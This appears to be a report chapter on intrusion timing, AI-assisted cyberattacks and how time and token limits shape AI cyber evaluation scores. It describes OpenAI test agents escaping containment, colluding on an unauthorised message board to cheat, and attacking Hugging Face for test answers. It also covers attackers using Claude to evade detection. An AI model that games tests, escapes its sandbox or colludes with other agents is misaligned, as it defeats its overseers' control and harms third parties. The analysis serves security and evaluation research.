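The published figures also cover different sets of attackers. CrowdStrike's average includes only criminals, while Mandiant's median also includes spies and fake employees. Kutscher describes a growing difference in pace between criminal groups, which aim for immediate impact, and espionage groups, which try to stay as long as possible. The average time intruders take to reach a second machine can therefore fall in CrowdStrike's data while the median time to detection rises in Mandiant's.

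Defenders need the two numbers for different purposes. If a company wants to confine an intruder to the first machine, P in Schwartau's rule is 29 minutes. His imaginary network, with its nine minutes and ten seconds, would stop the average criminal but not the fastest. A team that needs 20 minutes to respond would have nine minutes left to detect the intrusion. A long dwell time means the company has also missed many later chances to catch the intruder, including every login and file access since the first day.

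### Volt Typhoon

The US government links the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partners in four other countries, reports signs that the group had access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Most of the known victims provided communications, energy, transport or water services in the United States and its territories. Some were small organisations with limited security.

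The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment during a future crisis. Its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. In one confirmed case the intruders had reached an industrial control system and could have moved to a second.

After securing its access, the group did very little except continue to study the network. It returned to the same organisations over several years to check and renew its access. CISA describes one victim where it probably did this three times in four years, and another where it did so twice in nine months.

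This low level of activity helps explain how a foothold can last so long. The race formula assumes that the risk of detection builds up with every hour inside, but much of the risk may come only when the intruder is active. If staff notice an intruder on average once in every 240 hours of activity, the intruder has a 78 per cent chance of remaining unnoticed through 60 hours of activity. Those 60 hours would take five years at one hour a month, but just over a week at eight hours a day. The quiet intruder still runs some risk between visits, because a deliberate search might find what they left behind.

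CISA's five-year figure applies only to "some" victims, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical intrusion lasts. If defenders were equally likely to detect an intrusion on any given day and took a year on average, about one intrusion in 150 would still last at least five years. A group that breaks into enough organisations will therefore have some very old footholds, even if defenders find most of its intrusions much sooner.

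### Hidden and repeated takeovers in FlipIt

An intruder who wants to be present when a crisis comes never finishes the job, so there is no T to put into the formula. The relevant measure is the share of time the intruder has control. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), from the laboratories of the security company RSA, presents a game based on that measure.

In one game model, an attacker and a defender compete for a single resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move carries a penalty. Neither can see who has control until they move, so a defender may take a penalty to recover a resource that the attacker had not taken. Each player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus the average penalty for their moves.

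The defender in this game resets a machine or changes a password at intervals, without waiting for an alert, and so removes even an attacker nobody has noticed. Suppose a takeover costs the attacker as much as three days of control are worth. If the defender resets the machine every day, the attacker gains at most one day of control from each takeover, so every takeover is a loss. If a reset costs the defender only a tenth of a day's control, daily resets leave the defender with a score of 0.9. Van Dijk and colleagues proved more generally that a defender who moves often enough can make the attacker give up, but this is worthwhile only if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. If both sides move at regular intervals and their costs are equal, each controls the resource half the time and spends as much on moves as that control is worth.

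Resetting a server on a regular schedule is a weakness if the attacker can find out when the last reset happened. If Marlow resets a server every Sunday night, the attacker can retake it a few minutes later and hold it for almost the whole week. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that the defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals between resets from an exponential distribution. The chance of a reset in the next hour is then always the same, so knowing the time of the last one doesn't help the attacker. In their simulations, it worked even better to wait a fixed time after each reset and then a random time.

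Monitoring helps in FlipIt too, because a defender who learns when the attacker moves can time resets better and spend less on unnecessary ones. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to practical questions such as how often to require password changes and how often to replace a virtual machine with a clean copy.

FlipIt thus covers an attacker who comes back after each eviction, which the formula for a single race cannot do. But its basic version has only one resource and assumes that every move succeeds. Real systems have several resources, so *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to cover them. Moves can also fail in practice. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survives both restarts and the usual clean-up, so a company may pay for a reset and leave the intruder in control.

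## How automation changes the time available to each side

After entry, the outcome depends on how long the intruder takes to finish the job and how long the defender takes to detect the intrusion and respond. AI tools can shorten all three times. They also make each hour of an attacker's work less expensive, which matters most before entry.

### Four effects on attackers

Most simply, automation makes each step faster. After running a command, a person may need several minutes to read the result and decide what to do next, while an agent may need seconds. The gain is smaller if the intruder has to wait for something, such as an employee logging in the next morning. If a 20-hour job consists of 18 hours of work and two hours of waiting, working ten times faster cuts it to 3.8 hours, not two.

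Agents can also work in parallel. Ten agents can search a hundred machines in a tenth of the time one would take, provided none has to wait for another's results. The attacker could instead use the ten agents to attempt intrusions at ten companies at once, though each intrusion would take as long as it would with one agent.

Automation makes it cheaper for attackers to keep trying after failures. In the earlier ransomware example, 160 hours of preparation at $100 an hour had to raise the chance of success by 37 percentage points to pay off. At $5 an hour, another invented figure, two points would be enough. A program can also watch hundreds of companies at once for a brief opening.

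Automation can make an attack easier or harder to notice. A fast agent may repeat failed actions hundreds of times and set off alerts that a careful person would have avoided. But attackers also use AI to disguise their work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84 per cent had used Claude to help avoid detection, while only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a network. These figures show what attackers wanted from Claude, not whether the disguises worked, and they cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

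Most of these attackers were therefore using AI for preparation, though that may be changing. Guru and colleagues scored each account on how much AI had helped the attacker and how much harm could follow. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers also saw more requests for help with work inside networks, but said better detection may have contributed to the rise.

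### Why a shorter intrusion can involve more work

Suppose one person would need 20 hours to find the customer contracts in Marlow Freight's network, but the attacker uses 30 agents that find them in two. The attacker has then put 60 agent-hours into the intrusion instead of 20 human hours. Even if all six of Marlow's security staff worked on nothing else from the first minute, they could put in only 12 person-hours before the agents finished. The time asymmetry has grown even though the intrusion is shorter.

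An agent-hour can produce more or less work than a human hour. Thirty agents may repeat each other's searches, or one agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day. Counting agent-hours therefore shows how much effort an attacker has used, but not how much useful work it produced.

Lower costs can also let attackers prepare more before they break in. An attacker could buy 3,200 hours of automated preparation at $5 an hour for the $16,000 that once paid for 160 hours of human work. Opportunistic criminals would probably spread those hours over many companies, while an espionage service could use them all on a single target.

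### A tenfold speed-up in the detection race

The table applies the race formula from the previous section, exp(−(T − R)/m), to a human intruder who needs 20 hours and a team that takes four hours on average to detect one. It then makes the intruder ten times faster.

| Intruder | Needs (T) | Mean time to detect (m) | Response (R) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 hours | 4 hours | Immediate | 0.7% |
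| Ten times faster | 2 hours | 24 minutes | Immediate | 0.7% |
| Ten times faster, but alerts come no sooner | 2 hours | 4 hours | Immediate | 61% |
| Human | 20 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1% |
| Ten times faster | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 100% |
| Ten times faster | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 8% |
| Ten times faster | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 1% |

If an intruder performs ten times as many actions an hour, and each action is as likely to set off an alert as before, alerts come ten times sooner. If the defenders respond immediately, the intruder gains nothing from working faster. If they take two hours to respond, the fast intruder finishes before anyone can intervene, even if the first action sets off an alert. To bring the intruder's chance of finishing back down to 1 per cent, the defenders have to respond ten times faster too, in 12 minutes instead of two hours.

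Speed therefore helps an intruder against delays that don't depend on how fast the intruder works. For example, an alert may wait an hour in a queue, an analyst may need 20 minutes to reach a manager, or a scan may run only once a night. But if software raises the alarm after a certain number of suspicious actions, a faster intruder just triggers it sooner.

Avoiding alerts matters less when the response is slow. If AI help makes each of the fast intruder's actions half as likely to set off an alert, the chance of success against an immediate response rises from 0.7 per cent to 8 per cent. The chance is already 100 per cent against a two-hour response, so setting off fewer alerts adds nothing. Speed also adds little against a company that takes ten days to notice any intruder, because the human intruder already succeeds more than nine times in ten. Faster intruders increase the risk most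 for companies that detect human intruders quickly but still need an hour or two to act.

### Continuous triage and automated containment

A model can read alerts overnight, and it can read all 3,000 of a company's daily alerts instead of half. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, uses language models to pick out the alerts that matter. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed an intrusion in July 2026.

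Sorting alerts that other software has already selected is easier than searching the raw logs. Simbian, a company that sells AI tools to security teams, tested the harder task in its Cyber Defense Benchmark. The Indian Express reports that each test contained between 75,000 and 135,000 log entries, 1 to 5 per cent of them malicious, and gave the model no hints about where to look. Simbian tested 11 models in 859 runs, and no model found all the threats in any run. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, covered about half of the attack stages but flagged only 4 to 5 per cent of the malicious entries.

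Those two results matter for different jobs. Staff who want to remove an intruder completely need to know nearly everything the intruder did, so missing 95 per cent of the entries would be a serious problem. They may need only one convincing entry to raise the alarm, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported an average of 113 per run. Whether that is a useful warning depends on how many harmless entries it also reported. An analyst could work with 113 real finds in a list of 150, but not in a list of 10,000.

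Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's founder, concluded that none of the models came close to doing a good job on defence. His company benefits if customers believe that general-purpose models are not enough on their own. The benchmark used recorded logs, so no intruder could react to what the models did. Stronger models have also come out since Simbian published it in April 2026. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites the benchmark as evidence that current models fail badly at unsupervised hunting, but does not test this independently.

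The survey describes better results when models do the narrower task of turning written reports of known attacks into draft detection rules. One system, by Schwartz and colleagues, reached 92 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall, so few of its results were wrong and it missed very little. Models can therefore already save defenders time on documented attacks, even if they search poorly for undocumented ones.

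Automated containment can remove the wait for a person to respond once software has identified an intrusion. If Marlow's software disconnects a suspect machine within a minute of an alert, the fast intruder's chance of success falls from 100 per cent back to 0.7 per cent. But the software will also disconnect machines by mistake. Suppose it acts on the ten most suspicious of Marlow's 300 daily alerts, and nine of the ten are false. Nine employees lose their computers for an hour, which the company can tolerate. It can't tolerate the same mistake on the server that routes the lorries, so it will probably exempt that server. The machines a company exempts may be the ones an intruder most wants to reach.

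### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can also use AI before anyone attacks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports on a two-week search of the institute's own staging platform. The search assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data. One model found a way to do this by combining five separate steps, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

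These prices leave out the engineers' time. AISI tried three methods, and having a model read the source code was the easiest to start but took the most human time. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or the result of deliberate choices, and sorting them required the most experienced engineers. If a model produces 100 reports and an engineer needs half an hour for each, checking takes 50 hours however quickly the model wrote them. The other two methods, running an agent on the live staging system and having a security researcher direct a model, took more work to set up but gave more conclusive results.

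Attackers can use the same tools, but they have less information than defenders and may set off alerts while searching. Defenders can read their own source code and test it for as long as they like. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An attacker's agent could therefore have searched undetected for some time at a company with only the basic system.

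Networks keep changing, so defenders need to search for gaps repeatedly. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion recommends that companies have their own AI agents attack their systems continuously to find gaps opened by changes. Defenders who do this can find a mistake made last week without waiting for the next annual review.

A flaw that is found quickly can still take days to fix. Suppose an AI tool finds a flaw in Marlow's dispatch system on a Monday and drafts a correction within an hour. Engineers test it for two days on a copy of the system, because a faulty correction could stop deliveries just as an attack could. A manager approves it on Friday, and staff install it on Sunday night, when the lorries are parked. The process takes six days, and drafting the correction ten times faster would save only 54 minutes. An attacker's agent that found the flaw on Monday could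 use it that afternoon.

Marlow can shorten those six days by automating the tests, letting staff approve urgent corrections themselves, or installing the correction on a few machines first. It could also switch off the affected feature until Sunday. Each option carries some risk of an outage, so a company has to decide in advance how much disruption it will accept to fix flaws faster. Delays like these probably account for part of the 43 days that organisations in Verizon's data needed to fix a flaw completely.

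### Three attacks that used AI

Three recent campaigns show how attackers have used the extra speed and labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) covers a campaign against FortiGate devices, which filter traffic entering and leaving a company's network. In the third campaign, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and both companies published accounts.

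| | GTG-1002 | FortiGate campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No start date given; sessions spanned several days | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | About 4.5 days in July 2026, of which 2.5 inside Hugging Face |
| Scale | About 30 organisations | More than 600 devices in more than 55 countries | One main target; about 700 agents |
| Human involvement | 10–20 per cent of the effort | One person or a small group, using AI for tools and plans | People started the test; nobody directed the attack |
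| Outcome | A handful of successful intrusions, with data stolen | Several organisations' central account systems taken over | Administrator control of several groups of machines; five customer datasets accessed |
| Time to detection | Not given | Not given for the victims | At most 2.5 days for Hugging Face; 8 days after entry for OpenAI |

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the work in between. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. At these rates, one person who did nothing else could supervise roughly 18 to 30 such jobs at once. The clearest gain was therefore that a small team could work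 on many organisations at the same time.

In these examples, people account for 3 to 5 per cent of the time, well below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20 per cent of the effort. Choosing targets and checking results may explain the difference. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to verify its findings.

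At its peak the campaign made several requests a second, which no person could do by hand. But the jobs in Anthropic's examples still took hours, so the request rate is a poor measure of how quickly an intrusion finished. Claude could also resume work over several days without a person having to reconstruct what it had done. The group apparently passed its access to other teams after the first round of spying, so victims may have had intruders in their networks long after Claude's part was over.

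Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its monitoring. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts and notified victims. An attacker who uses a hosted model can therefore be detected by the model's supplier as well as by the victim, and both risks grow as the campaign goes on. An attacker who runs a model on private machines avoids detection by the supplier. Anthropic cannot tell how common such attackers are, because it sees only the use of its own models.

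### The FortiGate campaign

The FortiGate attacker was far less skilled, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The attacker moved quickly across many devices rather than working patiently on one company, and got in through weak passwords and missing login protections, without exploiting any flaw in the FortiGate devices. AI services wrote the attacker's tools and plans. A person working 40 hours a week would have had about 220 hours during the campaign, or 22 minutes for each captured device, and less after subtracting time spent on failed attempts.

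The attacker got further at some organisations, copying complete sets of login credentials and trying to reach backup systems, a common step before ransomware. At better-protected organisations, the attacker usually failed and moved on to an easier target. AWS found repeated notes of failure in the attacker's files, including one that described a victim's main systems as "well-protected". AI let this attacker make many more attempts but did not enable them to adapt when the plan failed.

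AWS judged that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is an informed opinion, not a measured comparison, and criminals were scanning the internet for weak passwords long before they had language models. AWS found the campaign because the attacker had left plans and stolen data on a publicly readable server. The discovery is not evidence of how quickly the victims noticed the attack, and a more careful attacker would have been harder to find.

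### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and intended to keep the agents off the internet. Some agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find the test's answers there. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident with METR, which evaluates AI models. According to a summary by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

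The agents left a record of about 17,600 actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that these span about four and a half days, although the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until the third day, 11 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds. A few people typing quickly could match this pace for an hour, but not for four days and nights. The pace was uneven, with 44 per cent of the actions taking place on 11 July after a quiet day of exploration, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator control over several groups of machines.

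The agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday. Their dwell time was therefore at most two and a half days, far below Mandiant's median of 14 days, but Hugging Face still acted too late to prevent the takeover. According to noze, several of the company's monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

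Hugging Face used AI in its investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would normally take days. But it lost time at the start because the commercial models it tried first had safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack data. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Defenders can avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

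The agents took little compared with the access they gained. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. The clean-up was much larger than the theft, as Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a SANS training course on attacks against AI systems.

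OpenAI had more warning than its victim, Hugging Face. On 27 June its monitoring software flagged agents probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a shared server, so they took the server offline and revoked the agents' access. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and within two days agents had escaped through a different flaw. It detected suspicious activity again on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Faster detection would have made no difference to the June alert, because the delay came from the decision to let the test continue.

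The agents persisted partly because OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to keep working on difficult problems. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. A human attacker would probably have abandoned many of the unsolved tasks, but the agents looked for other ways to get the answers.

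Both companies have an interest in how others see the incident, but their accounts agree on the main events. The agents were looking for test answers, so the case gives little evidence of how long an AI attacker could stay hidden if it tried to. The case does show that a campaign can outlast the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's shared server.

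## How limits on time and computation lower a measured score

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for four and a half days. Most tests stop an agent much sooner, and the time limit alone can decide whether a model scores 0 or 100 per cent. In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model reached its goal in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every attempt after two hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July that failed every time.

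### How to count runs that reach the limit

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts with a two-hour limit. Four succeed, six end because the agent gives up or wrongly declares itself finished, and ten are censored, meaning they are still going when the time runs out. Counting the censored runs as failures gives a success rate of 20 per cent, and leaving them out gives 40 per cent. Without the limit, the rate could be anything from 20 per cent, if all ten failed, to 70 per cent, if all ten succeeded.

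Testers usually count censored runs as failures, so the published score is the lowest one that fits the results. Leaving out runs that reach the limit would not correct this, because those runs are more likely to involve hard tasks. Leaving out a run that stopped for an unrelated reason is more reasonable. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, while an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would give a score of 92 per cent, although the fault had nothing to do with the model.

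The share of runs cut off by a limit varies widely between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports why runs ended on several benchmarks. When the models received no feedback, 34.5 per cent of runs used up the token budget on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. No runs used it up on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because the models began repeating their answers long before they reached the limit.

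A limit can also affect one model much more than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of electronic circuit design, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. A longer limit might raise GLM-5.3 Flash's score but could not raise GPT-6 Astra's.

### The limits in current tests

Two recent benchmarks show how widely the limits differ. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that already has a foothold can keep it through restarts and the loss of its original login. The table compares their limits with AISI's limits on its range "The Last Ones" and on its narrow capture-the-flag tasks, which test one skill at a time. A step is one action by the agent, and a turn is one round in which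 the model reads the latest results and replies.

| Test | Limit on each attempt | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange, web applications | 150 steps and 2 hours | 3 |
| AgentCyberRange, company networks | 500 steps and 2 hours | 3 |
| CyberPersistBench | 40 turns and 160 messages | 3 |
| AISI's narrow tasks, for tracking trends | 2.5 million tokens | 5 for recent models |
| AISI's narrow tasks, with a larger budget | 50 million tokens | 5 |
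| "The Last Ones" | 100 million tokens | Usually 5 or 10 |

When a test has two limits, the agent stops at whichever it reaches first. On AgentCyberRange's company networks, GLM-5.1 ran for an average of 111 of the 120 minutes allowed. That average means at most one run in seven ended within the first hour, so the time limit probably stopped many of the others.

A time limit that looks strict may still allow many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 37 million tokens on the same networks within the two hours. That is about 15 times the budget AISI allows when it tracks trends, and over a third of the budget it allows on "The Last Ones".

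### Why testers set limits

Cost is an obvious reason to limit the tokens in a test run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that the most expensive cost less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues ran 71 of AISI's narrow tasks five times each, which at $10 a run would cost about $3,550 per model. On AISI's cyber ranges, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

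A government institute can afford these sums, but AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons. Keeping the same limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the narrow tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

Testers may also have only a few days with a model before its release. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model mid-month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. In four days, testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't run one that lasts a month.

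Until recently, a low limit also had little effect on the measured score. AISI notes that earlier models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost. It says this changed with models released from November 2025.

Irregular, which worked with AISI on that study, suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 runs at each of three lengths. Short runs cost $1 each and two succeed, for $50 per success. Longer runs cost $8 each and 30 succeed, for $27. Very long runs cost $25 each and 34 succeed, for $74. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, but a tester who stops there misses four successes. An espionage service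 that wants one particular ministry's plans might be willing to pay for the very long runs.

### How a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

AI models use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared token use with human task time on 78 narrow cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task. Token use followed a power law, rising in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

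If the power is 1 and a one-hour task needs two million tokens, a budget of 2.5 million is enough for tasks of up to 75 minutes. With that budget, an agent has more than seven times the tokens it needs for a ten-minute task but less than a sixth of what it needs for an eight-hour task, so it cannot finish the longer one.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Under its own power law, a one-hour task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The round figures rise more steeply than that, so they are useful only as rough orders of magnitude.

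The power law may be too flat for long tasks. It covers only tasks that some agent solved, so any task that needed more than the available budget is missing from the data. It also counts only the successful run that used the least computation on each task, and a typical run would need more. The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

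### What larger budgets added

For their first results, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave models 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt, with software that summarised earlier work when a model ran out of room for it. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens.

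Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with two million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60 per cent. A score can therefore keep rising, but each further point takes more and more tokens.

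McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Ten of the models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, attempted the narrow cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Agents received feedback from the test software on whether they had succeeded, but not on how close they were. All ten were still improving at the token limit.

The standard for "still improving" was low, however. A model's score only had to be rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. With 71 tasks and five runs each, two more successes between 25 and 50 million tokens were enough. The finding therefore shows only that the models had not quite stopped improving, and any further gains might have been small.

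Newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on the cyber tasks, though this was less consistent on other benchmarks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

AISI estimates that the best current models succeed in 80 per cent of attempts at cyber tasks that take a human about two hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and at tasks that take about 14 hours when the limit is 50 million. One recent model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at that success rate, rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours over the same range. Progress also looks faster with the higher limit because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens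 than at 2.5 million.

AISI got these figures by fitting a curve of a model's success rate against human task time and finding where it crosses 80 per cent. The 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation, because in May 2026 AISI put the longest task in its collection at 12 hours and counted only six of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that budget. The model may have failed on some shorter tasks, or the six may be easier for a model than their human times suggest.

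The horizon also grew only sevenfold when the token budget grew 20-fold. It would have grown 20-fold if tokens were the only constraint and the horizon were proportional to the budget. A larger budget removes one cause of failure, but the agent can still fail for other reasons, such as lacking a skill or not recovering from an early mistake.

### Results on "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy

"The Last Ones" is a better test of long work than the narrow tasks because it has 32 linked steps and takes an estimated 20 hours of human work. The table gives results with 100 million tokens, from AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview and its May update.

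| Model | Attempts | Average steps completed | Attempts that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | Not given | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | Not given | 3 |

No model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, all four models would have had a completion rate of zero, and only the average number of steps could have distinguished them. AISI did stop many runs at 10 million. For example, it ran 15 attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 to 10 million tokens but only five to 100 million, so the later part of that model's curve is based on a third as many runs.

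Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three or fewer times in about 27 per cent of such sets, and six or more times in about 26 per cent. The rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version was the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

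McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview's score levelled off near the top of the scale before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared on this range, also levelled off before that point, but at a low score. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has almost finished the test or that it is stuck. The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the whole range. It also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about seven months behind the leading closed ones.

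Zero Energy, AISI's harder replacement range, has stronger protections than earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route to the goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as calling this a rapid advance since April 2026.

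A 24-hour limit would have let more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finish, but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra would have looked much less capable because it was slower, even though it solved the range every time it was able to finish.

A longer run would not fix some weaknesses in these results. A mistake in the range's setup gave both models more access at the start than AISI had intended. This made the test easier, so the times might have been longer with the intended starting point. The network was also small, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and software protected the machines but no active defender responded.

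### Three forecasts from one two-hour score

Suppose an agent attacks 100 targets for two hours each and succeeds on ten. How many would it take over in 40 hours?

Suppose an agent solves ten of 100 targets in the first two hours. If it has the same constant chance of solving each target, it fails on 90 per cent of the remaining targets in each two-hour period. After 20 periods, or 40 hours, the unsolved share is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, so the agent has succeeded on 88 per cent. If the agent can solve only 12 of the targets at all, its score never passes 12 per cent, however long the test lasts. If each doubling of time adds 5.4 points, as in AISI's illustration for tokens, the score after 40 hours is 33 per cent.

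| Time allowed | Same constant rate for every target | Equal gain from each doubling | Only 12 per cent solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| 40 hours | 88% | 33% | 12% |

All three columns have the same value at two hours, so a two-hour score cannot distinguish them. A one-hour score would hardly help, because a difference between 5 and 7 successes in 100 could easily be chance. At eight hours, the columns differ enough for a score to show which one is closest. All three leave out the possibility that someone detects the agent and stops it.

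The middle column is probably the most realistic for a varied set of targets. Some can be compromised quickly, some take ten times as long and some a hundred times as long, so each increase in time allows another group to be compromised. A constant rate is more plausible for many attempts on similar targets.

If testers let each agent run for eight hours and record when it succeeds, they can calculate the score for any shorter limit from the same runs. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way and recommend publishing the whole curve. A calculated one-hour score may differ from the score in a real one-hour test, though, because an agent that knows it has only an hour may work differently from one that expects to have eight.

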